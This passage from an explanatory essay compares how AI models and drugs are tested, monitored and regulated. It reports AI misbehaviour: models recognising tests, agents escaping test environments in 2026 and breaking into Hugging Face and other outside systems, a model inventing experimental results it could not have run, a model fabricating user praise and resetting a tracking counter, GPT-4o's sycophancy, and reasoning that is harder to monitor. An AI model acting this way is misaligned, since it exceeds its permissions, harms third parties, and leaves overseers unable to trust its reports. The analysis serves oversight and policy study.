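If the model detects that half the sessions are tests, the team can compensate by running twice as many, but more sessions add nothing if it detects all of them.

The overall share of sessions that a model recognises as tests can also be misleading. Of the 3,000 sessions, 2,900 might be routine while the other 100 offer a chance to do something seriously harmful. A model that recognises only those 100 has recognised just over 3% of the sessions, but the team has learned nothing about how it would respond to a real opportunity.

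A model could also escape detection without recognising a test, by misbehaving so rarely that it would probably do so only after release. To check whether its models could do this on instruction, Anthropic asked them to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, in 1% of cases. When the models had to find their own source of randomness, none took the action in 4,000 samples, though a model following the instruction would have done so about 40 times. When given a random string to base the choice on, they managed it, but Mythos 5.1 took the action less often than instructed. The result is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic notes that a model that misbehaves less often than intended is harder to catch with a test of fixed size.

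### Flaws that depend on the situation

A model's rate of misconduct can vary greatly between situations. In one fixed set of training tasks, Anthropic's software never flagged Mythos 5.1 for misusing passwords or other credentials. Across all its training tasks, some of them newer, the rate was 0.43%. In the login-screen test, the model tried to guess a password every time. The measures differ somewhat, because the software flags only clear-cut cases. Still, someone who had seen only the first result would have had no reason to expect the last.

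An average over many situations can hide such a flaw. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 has a certain feature, and a model does something dangerous in half of those conversations. The average rate is 1 in 200,000, so a test of 10,000 typical conversations would miss the problem 95% of the time. Testing ten conversations with the feature would almost certainly reveal it, but the testers would have to know to include them. The average rate would be irrelevant to a business whose conversations all have that feature, because the model would do something dangerous in half of them.

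Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its publicly available models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Without internet access, it could not have reached them, and the institute would have learned less about what the model would do.

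Anthropic lists several situations that its automated audit of Mythos 5.1 covered poorly, including very long sessions, work alongside other AI models, languages other than English, and tasks that can't be completed without breaking out of the test environment. Six days after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

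A test may leave out some of the people who will use the model. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers test models as if every user were a typical adult. A child may not realise that a chatbot can be wrong, and an elderly person with failing memory may have full control of their savings. Drug trials that exclude children or very old patients have the same problem, but doctors can learn from a drug's label which groups the company did not study.

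### Identical copies, attackers and a changing product

Patients differ in their genes, illnesses and habits, so a drug that injures one person leaves most others unharmed. But an input that causes one copy of a model to fail will probably cause the others to fail too, because the copies are identical.

This matters even when the average rate of harm is the same. If a drug harms 1 in 10,000 of its million users, there will be about 100 cases, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that a million copies of a model share a flaw, and that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that triggers it in all of them. The average is 100 failures a day, but there would be none on almost every day and a million at once about every 27 years. All the test sessions run on a single day without that event would count as one trial, because none of them could have included the trigger.

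One advantage of identical copies is that AI testers can test the same model that people will use, while drug researchers have to worry about whether their patients resemble future users. A flaw they find in one copy is present in all of them, and a correction can reach every hosted copy at once.

Attackers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, whereas few patients look for the combination of medicines that will hurt them. If one prompt in 100,000 works, a test of 10,000 prompts will probably find nothing, but 1,000 attackers trying 1,000 prompts each will find about ten that work. Anyone can then copy those ten, so the success rate in the original test is no longer a good guide to how often attacks will succeed. Williams and Scurrell cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers fed malicious prompts to AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025.

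A drug company that changes a drug's formula must show the regulator that the new version is equivalent. AI products change much faster. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Outside testers may also never see the final version. METR (2026) published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on the day of release, but its observations dated from 23 September and were of an early version.

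The product also includes more than the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's stronger safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone, whereas organisations have to apply to use Mythos. At Fable 5's release, Anthropic inferred its alignment from tests of Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. But some of the safeguards pass a conversation to another model. Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse on several measures when Anthropic audited it with these handovers switched on, because the substitute model was less well aligned, though it was also less capable of helping someone do serious harm. The blogger paddo notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the product was on a substitute model.

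Customers also change the product by adding tools, writing their own instructions or fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own data). Carpenter and Ezell point out that these customers often know less about the model than its developer does and are less able to test it. A clean audit of the original model is some evidence about the modified one, but nobody has established how much.

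### Advantages of testing software

AI testers can stop a session, change one sentence and run it again from the same point, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5's attack on real systems. A doctor can't return a patient to an earlier point and withhold the drug. By repeating a session hundreds of times with and without the change, testers can find out whether that sentence caused the behaviour. Another advantage over drug research is that they can put every new model through the same thousands of scenarios.

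Auditors can also look for contradictions between a model's answers and its internal activity. In one session, a model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one version "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no way to run the game. Anthropic used software to translate the model's internal activity into words, and the translation described the model as inventing an account of an experiment. Such translations could reveal a problem in a conversation that looks clean. But they come from another trained system and may be wrong, and for Mythos 5.1 Anthropic mostly applied the software to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged.

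Researchers can try to stop a model from recognizing tests. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is a little like blinding in a drug trial, where patients do not know which treatment they are getting. The method worked on a model built for the experiment, but a tester who used it on an ordinary model would need a way to check that it had fully removed the model's ability to recognize tests.

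The reasoning that many models write out before answering is easier to inspect, but it may become less useful. OpenAI says its results for GPT-6 Astra underline the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading this text. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was better than most of its predecessors at keeping particular words out of its reasoning when told to, and treats this as weak evidence that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

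A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also record how people use it. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use and found oddities that occurred in fewer than 0.001% of responses. In one, Fable 5.1 made up a message of praise from a user and reset a counter meant to track how long people had failed to respond. Drug regulators instead depend on doctors and patients, who report only a small fraction of side effects.

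Such a developer can also withdraw the model or go back to an older version within hours, whereas a recalled drug may sit in bathroom cabinets for months. This limits the harm when a clean test turns out to be wrong, though it doesn't make the test more informative. In mid-2026 a US export ban took Fable 5 out of service, and it returned in July with filters that sent some difficult tasks to another model. Williams and Scurrell complain that trade policy and the developer's own disclosures governed this episode, and that no independent evaluator could contest the decisions. Someone still has to decide to withdraw a model, and with rofecoxib that decision took more than four years.

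None of this helps once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that define it, for anyone to download. The developer can't see how people use their copies, correct a flaw in them or take them back. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. Downloaded copies don't run out or expire, as a recalled drug eventually does. A mistaken clean result is therefore harder to correct for an open model than for a hosted one, unless someone steals the hosted model's weights.

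### Harms that leave no time to learn

Regulators who rely on drug surveillance accept that some people will be injured before anyone notices a problem. The United States suspended RotaShield, an infant vaccine, after only 15 reports of bowel obstruction. Each injury was serious but affected one infant, and the suspension prevented many more. The total harm was roughly the number of cases per week multiplied by the weeks officials took to notice and act.

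Many AI harms follow the same pattern. If a model gives bad medical advice or deletes someone's files, the developer can learn from the early complaints. But some people fear harms such as a model helping someone make a contagious pathogen, or copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control. The first such case could be a catastrophe, keep spreading after the developer switched the model off, or do damage that nobody could undo. Acting quickly after the first report would then not keep the total harm small. Carpenter and Ezell prefer learning by experiment, but they acknowledge this difficulty with it, saying that the worst outcomes could be hard to escape.

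A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that none will happen. By the rule of three, three years without a catastrophe puts the upper limit on their rate at about one a year, which is too high to be reassuring. That limit also assumes a constant risk, but models become more capable every few months. Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible. They note that regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

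People who think such catastrophes unlikely argue, among other things, that almost any technology looks intolerable if imagining a disaster is enough to condemn it. Carpenter and Ezell, who take the risks seriously, agree that a terrible scenario does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule, and that anyone who imagines one should also consider how people would respond to it. Governments and companies would act while a dangerous model spread.

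Another reply is that minor incidents will come first and serve as warnings, which is plausible for harms that build up gradually. The attacks by Mythos 5 could be an example. They caused alarm and led to investigations, and Anthropic says that in the incidents it examined, its models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been set. But we don't know how often such incidents lead to something worse, as we do for jaundice in a drug trial, and the worst harms might have no milder forms.

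Some opponents of licensing would rely on the courts instead, because the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful. That may work for harms on the scale of rofecoxib's, since Merck could afford its settlement. The threat protects much less against harms too large for any company to pay for.

An earlier draft of *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) suggested that rules on AI may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. If so, governments could try strict testing requirements and relax them if the danger proved exaggerated, as the FDA did with the heart trials it required for diabetes drugs. Critics would answer that the delays also do harm by keeping useful products from people in the meantime.

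## Who watches AI models after release, and how well?

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company's tests missed this behaviour, known as sycophancy.

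Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a release, but most concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching emotional reliance on the model.

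OpenAI also has experienced employees talk to each new model before release. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. The test results were good, however, and the company released the update because users had responded well.

Those responses were a poor guide, because people often like a model that agrees with them. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. So when OpenAI concluded that there was no problem, it was relying partly on the same kind of feedback that had helped cause it. A larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the new version.

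OpenAI staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI discounted an early warning, as Merck had with rofecoxib, but it withdrew its product in five days, while Merck took more than four years.

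OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even without firm numbers. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

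The company found the problem quickly because the flattery was common and easy to recognise. Two days of watching feedback would probably not reveal a behaviour that appears in one conversation in 100,000, or one that people enjoy.

### What developers learn from real use

Developers run software that checks conversations for forbidden uses such as fraud and hacking. Employees can investigate and close the accounts it flags. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and, over about ten days, traced it to a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Monitoring catches some serious misuse, but outsiders don't know how much it misses. To estimate this, a developer could plant known cases of misuse in the traffic as positive controls and publish the share that its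 software caught.

Developers study usage in bulk to learn about ordinary conversations that go wrong. In late 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. The researchers tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. The minimum size protects privacy, but it may also hide a harm that has happened to only a handful of people.

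In early 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published a study that searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100,000 cases in a billion conversations. Users also rated conversations more highly when the potential for this harm was greater, so the mistake OpenAI made with GPT-4o would be easy to repeat.

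OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in a given week, an estimated 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. That is not a count of people ChatGPT harmed, because some people are suicidal in any week whether or not they use a chatbot, and OpenAI gave no background rate for comparison.

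Developers can also turn past conversations into tests. In a method OpenAI described in December 2025, researchers remove identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations and have a new model write a new final answer. These prompts resemble real use far more closely than invented ones, and are harder for models to recognise as tests. With this method, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, which probably no one would have thought to test for in advance. The method works less well for long tasks with tools, because researchers have to simulate how the tools would respond to the new model's actions.

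All these methods require the developer to see the conversations. The developer keeps no copy under some business customers' contracts, and it cannot see what people do with models they have downloaded.

### What developers must report

Developers choose whether to publish studies like these, but California has required them to report certain incidents since January 2026. The European Union has similar rules, and a New York law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

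| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
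| How fast | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Near misses | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | No |
| Harm during testing | Yes, if it meets the definition | The same | Disputed |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

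The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain types, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
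- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind of incident can be a near miss, because nobody has to be hurt. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception. Without that exception, auditors who provoke deception on purpose might have to report it every time they succeed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions. Its 72-hour reporting period begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

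These thresholds are much higher than those for drugs. A drug company has to report even a single hospital admission for a suspected side effect not listed on the label. If a chatbot's advice contributed to one person's death, the developer would probably not have to tell California unless it had also lost control of the model. The fines are modest too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company the law counts as large. New York's limit rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

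The EU's definition covers smaller harms. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers two days to file a first report on disrupted infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harms. Near misses do not count because the definition requires actual harm.

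The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Companies often find dangerous behaviour at this stage, and in 2026 the exemption became the main point of dispute.

### The 2026 break-ins

During security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, AI agents got out onto the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents entered part of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic found four such cases involving its own agents.

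In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents escaping their test environment but let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The public learned of the Hugging Face breach in July and of the warnings on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report.

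In another case, independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI had formally reported the Hugging Face break-in, but not a third case, in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board.

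It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the rules, because the Act does not say exactly how serious an incident must be to be reportable. Euractiv suggests that the company may interpret the reporting duty narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models on the market, but an internal research model was mainly responsible for that break-in.

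California's law would not clearly have required a report either. Nothing made public suggests that the break-ins injured anyone or did damage approaching $1 billion. The only remaining clause covers deceiving the developer, and an agent can break into someone else's computer without doing that.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the answers. Formal investigations could open that month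 or in January, and a company found at fault could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Some lawyers think the research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act describes real-world testing as gathering data on a system in its intended use. That description fits a planned field trial better than an agent that escapes by accident.

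Drug law is strict during trials. In the United States, a company that suspects its drug caused an unexpected serious reaction must report it within 15 days, or within seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The volunteers need this protection because so little is known about the drug. Unlike those volunteers, the organisations that the AI agents broke into had not agreed to take part.

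### What AI surveillance lacks

Drug regulators combine spontaneous reports with health records from systems such as Sentinel. The AI equivalents are mostly at an early stage, though AI developers have one useful kind of information that drug regulators lack.

AI has no generally used equivalent of MedDRA, the dictionary for coding drug reports. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in as a security issue and later as the result of misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. Another developer could easily classify the same event differently. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a common format with 29 items. California's law lists four: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The list does not include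 the model's name or version, and without those nobody can tell whether one model causes more trouble than another.

The public can search individual drug safety reports, but California and New York exempt AI incident reports from their public records laws. Both states will instead publish anonymised totals each year, California from January 2027 and New York from 2028. These totals may not give the number of reports on each product, which researchers need to calculate a proportional reporting ratio. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, names products, but it relies heavily on news stories and so mostly records harms that journalists noticed.

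Drug regulators struggle to find out how many people take a drug. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count every conversation, and could publish that count for each version of the model alongside the number of incidents. But it usually cannot see what happens afterwards, because the chat record ends when the person closes the window. Sentinel, by contrast, can connect a prescription to a hospital admission months later.

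Sentinel's records also come from insurers and hospitals, which do not make the drugs. With hosted AI models, the developer holds most of the records and decides who may study them. Sentinel's method might still work for these models. A regulator could send every developer the same program for detecting some harmful behaviour and get back only counts, while the conversations stayed on the developer's computers. Clio shows that companies can already analyse conversations in bulk without analysts reading them. A regulator would still have to check that each company ran the program on all its records, since Anthropic's first search for break-ins left some out by mistake.

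After approving a drug, the FDA can order the company to study a suspected risk. Neither California's law nor New York's gives officials a similar power over a released AI model, though New York's new office may write further reporting rules. The EU's system is closer to the one for drugs, but it has hardly any record yet. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, and developers that sign the EU code agree to keep monitoring their models after release and to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's list of situations that its audit covered poorly resembles the list of gaps in a European drug company's risk management plan, but only the drug company has to say how it will fill the gaps.

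### Proposals and objections

August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes an audit of a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but had begun opening students' personal records. It did nothing further with them, and the engineers fixed the fault without recording it because no rule required them to. August, who does such audits professionally, finds that most organisations keep no list of near misses. The EU's reporting duties for high-risk AI systems will not begin until December 2027, and they would not cover this chatbot.

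August proposes that developers register frontier models before release, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline and allow independent audits of their test environments. The audits would address the gap that the break-ins exposed, because an auditor with access in late May could have seen the same warnings as OpenAI's staff, though the auditor might not have acted on them.

Reporting every near miss could overwhelm a small office. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The FDA handles millions of reports a year, but it has standard terms, trained coders and statistical screening. Companies may also fear that a candid report will be used against them as evidence. To address this fear in American aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme since 1976. People who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually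 avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for AI could collect near misses separately from the serious incidents that developers must report to regulators.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should implement its law, SB 53. It warns that early rules may turn out badly and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. It favours letting developers design their own safeguards while the government gathers evidence and checks the companies' claims. The report says this will work only if California receives enough information about serious incidents. The high thresholds in SB 53 make that doubtful, because most of the useful evidence will come from events that kill nobody.

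Others want to monitor more closely how people use AI. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI in use, and finds that major companies already have the basic technology for 15 of them in commercial use. But when Ansari tests them against different adversaries, those 15 are ready only if the company cooperates and its users have low to medium skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a company with the resources of a powerful state, and people who fine-tune a model can remove controls built into it.

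Ansari acknowledges that monitoring individual requests threatens privacy much more than monitoring how companies train models, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. If they expect a government to read these conversations, some will stop asking for help. Sharing only counts would reduce the threat to privacy, but investigators who find a worrying count will want to read the cases behind it, as drug reviewers do. One compromise is to ask the people concerned for consent, or to start with conversations that users have chosen to report.

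Trade secrets are a more limited problem. California lets developers redact trade secrets from their public documents, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Regulators could see details that the public does not. But confidential reporting relies on the regulator to notice what is wrong. In the rofecoxib case, only a subpoena revealed what some of the trial's authors had known about the missing heart attacks.

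The hardest objection is that it is difficult to tell whether a chatbot caused harm. If suicidal people are more common among its users than in the general population, the chatbot may be harming them, or people in distress may be turning to it. Studies of painkiller users had the same difficulty. Replaying a conversation with another model shows what that model would have answered, but not what the person would then have done.

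Developers have ways to investigate this that drug researchers lack. They often switch millions of people to a new version within a day or two. If signs of distress rose after an update and fell when the company withdrew it, the update would be a likely cause, much as a drug is a likely cause of symptoms that go away when a patient stops taking it. A/B tests provide stronger evidence because they assign users to versions at random, as a clinical trial does with patients and treatments. OpenAI used its A/B test of a GPT-4o update to find out whether people liked it. It could have used the same test to look for harm, although users in such a test, unlike patients in a trial, may not know they are taking part.

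## How much should a clean test count in a decision to release?

Many cancer drugs damage nerves or weaken the immune system, and some occasionally kill a patient. Doctors prescribe them anyway, because untreated cancer is usually worse. Regulators approve them for the same reason, if the benefits outweigh both the known harms and those the trials may have missed. A clean trial puts an upper limit on the harm it could have missed, and regulators can accept a higher limit when patients lose more while the drug is off the market.

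The regulator can mistakenly approve a bad drug, or reject or delay a good one. It should demand more evidence when the first mistake would do more harm, and less when the second would.

### Why the best threshold depends on the disease

Trials of whether a drug works usually allow a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated which chance would do patients the least harm overall. The result was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual figure, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than usual.

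An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), covers 25 diseases and sets out the method. It measures losses on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. A patient who takes a useless drug loses 0.07 through side effects, an average based on national figures for harm from medical treatment. A patient who goes without a working drug loses more if the disease is more severe. Longer trials also add to the losses, because everyone waits for the result. With 1,000 patients per arm, the wait causes 4% as much loss as rejecting a working drug altogether.

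| Disease | Loss without a working drug | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Best trial size, per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The thresholds follow from a simple rule. If a drug is as likely to work as not before the trial, the regulator should approve it when

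(chance of this result if the drug works) / (chance of this result if it is useless) > (loss from a useless drug) / (loss from going without a working one)

For prostate cancer the right-hand side is 0.07/0.05, or 1.4, so the result has to be more likely from a working drug than from a useless one. For pancreatic cancer it is 0.07/0.71, or about 0.1. The regulator should then approve the drug even if the result is several times as likely from a useless drug as from a working one, because dying patients lose so little by trying it.

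The percentages depend on rough assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo gave every drug the same side effects and assumed that half of all drugs work. The only bad drugs they considered were ones with ordinary side effects and no benefit, not ones with hidden dangers. But their scale helps explain why regulators tolerate rare hidden dangers. If a death counts as 1, a harm that kills 1 user in 10,000 averages 0.0001 per patient, which is 1/500 of the harm of going without a working drug for prostate cancer. This reasoning holds only if each case harms one person.

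### The same rule for an AI model

For an AI developer, the costly mistake is to release an unsafe model, and the other is to hold back an acceptable one. The developer should release the model if the odds that it is acceptable exceed the ratio of those two costs. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a clean test = odds before × (chance of a clean test if acceptable) / (chance of a clean test if unsafe)

Suppose that nine in ten models like this one are acceptable, so the odds that this one is acceptable are 9 to 1 before testing. The costs in the table are invented.

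| Cost of releasing an unsafe model, compared with holding back an acceptable one | Odds needed | How many times likelier a clean test must be from an acceptable model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 to 1 | No test needed |
| 100 times | 100 to 1 | 11 |
| 10,000 times | 10,000 to 1 | 1,100 |

If an audit caught 90% of unsafe models and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would be ten times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one, just short of the ratio needed in the second row. Anthropic's automated investigator found a planted aim in 13% of attempts. At that rate, a clean audit would raise the odds that a model is acceptable from 9 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

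When a mistaken release would do great harm, no realistic audit can justify the release by itself. The developer also needs evidence that a disaster is less likely or would be less severe. METR's reviewers, for example, relied mainly on the models' limited abilities. People who agree about every test result can still disagree about a release if one of them thinks a catastrophe would be a hundred times worse.

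Holding back a model often does less harm than critics of regulation suggest, because people can keep using the previous one. For a similar reason, drug regulators ask for larger trials of a drug when a safe and effective alternative exists.

### Should AI have its own FDA?

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). The idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton attended, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Hinton put the cost of convincing the FDA about a new drug at around a billion dollars and wanted requirements for AI to be at least as strict (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*). He guessed that the world had only a year or two before the situation became much worse.

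Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, had raised a similar idea in May, when he said the administration might allow the release of advanced models only after they had been "proven safe," "just like an FDA drug." *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a critical essay that quotes him, also reports that the White House chief of staff then promised to support innovators rather than bureaucracy. Hassett's wording sets a higher standard than the FDA does, because no drug trial can prove that a drug is safe.

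Supporters of an approval system want to require developers to persuade someone outside their company that a model is safe before releasing it. At present, a developer can release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous.

#### The cost of delay

The essay's main objection is that caution also kills people. Its example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. American patients waited up to another decade for the FDA to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that delays to propranolol and related drugs killed thousands of people a year, and that delays to all drugs have killed tens of thousands per decade. It argues that officials are too careful because the public blames them when a drug does harm, but not when people die because they never received a useful one.

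This incentive is real, but the death tolls are less certain. The essay doesn't name the experts or explain their calculations, and any such estimate depends on how many patients would have taken the drug and how much it would have helped them. The harm from a delay is also easy to see once everyone knows the drug works. The FDA's delay over thalidomide looked like needless caution too, until news of the birth defects arrived. Isakov and colleagues' results support the critics for pancreatic cancer but not for prostate cancer, where the usual threshold is too lenient.

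A single wrong approval can also cause many deaths. The higher estimates for rofecoxib imply roughly 35,000 to 56,000 American deaths, about as many as the essay attributes to a decade of delays. Neither figure is reliable enough to show which mistake has killed more people.

The essay points out that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. But most of the drug's time is spent on research and trials rather than on the regulator's review. Outside tests of AI models currently take days or weeks, and requiring another month of testing would be a much smaller burden than requiring years.

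Whether an extra month of testing is worthwhile depends on how often the test catches unsafe models. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, releasing an unsafe model does 200 units of harm, and each week of delay does 1. A four-week audit that catches half of unsafe models prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 200, or 10 units of harm, while the delay does 4. If the audit catches only 13%, it prevents 2.6 units and isn't worth the wait. The critics would be largely right about a regulator that required long audits that catch few unsafe models.

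#### Favouritism and large companies

The essay also argues that approval favours large companies, which can pay for lawyers and withstand delays, over startups, universities and open-source developers. Hinton's comparison with a billion-dollar process makes this worry understandable. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by covering only the most expensive models, as California's reporting law does, since few small organisations can train them. That would help less if a small company's cheaper model later became just as dangerous. Finally, the essay objects that models produce speech, so an American court might treat compulsory approval as unconstitutional censorship.

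The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials would use a power to approve models to punish companies they dislike. It argues that the government already has such a power in practice. A 2026 executive order set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models and stated that they were not a licensing system. But when Anthropic widened access to Fable and Mythos, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic could not enforce the ban, so it shut the models down. Cato complains that nobody outside the negotiations knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

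Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but concedes that the FDA has an established process, technical grounds for its decisions and oversight by Congress. It considers the White House's informal system worse in some respects. ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal AI rules, says the administration regularly blocks releases "based on unspecified criteria". Both groups therefore have reason to want published standards, although they would disagree about how strict to make them.

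Publishing standards would be difficult because much of the necessary science and staff does not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, finds far more in the proposal about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would assess it. An agency would also face the enforcement problems that Carpenter and Ezell describe. If a government created an agency before it had good tests, the agency's approval might reassure people more than the evidence justified.

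### Release in stages

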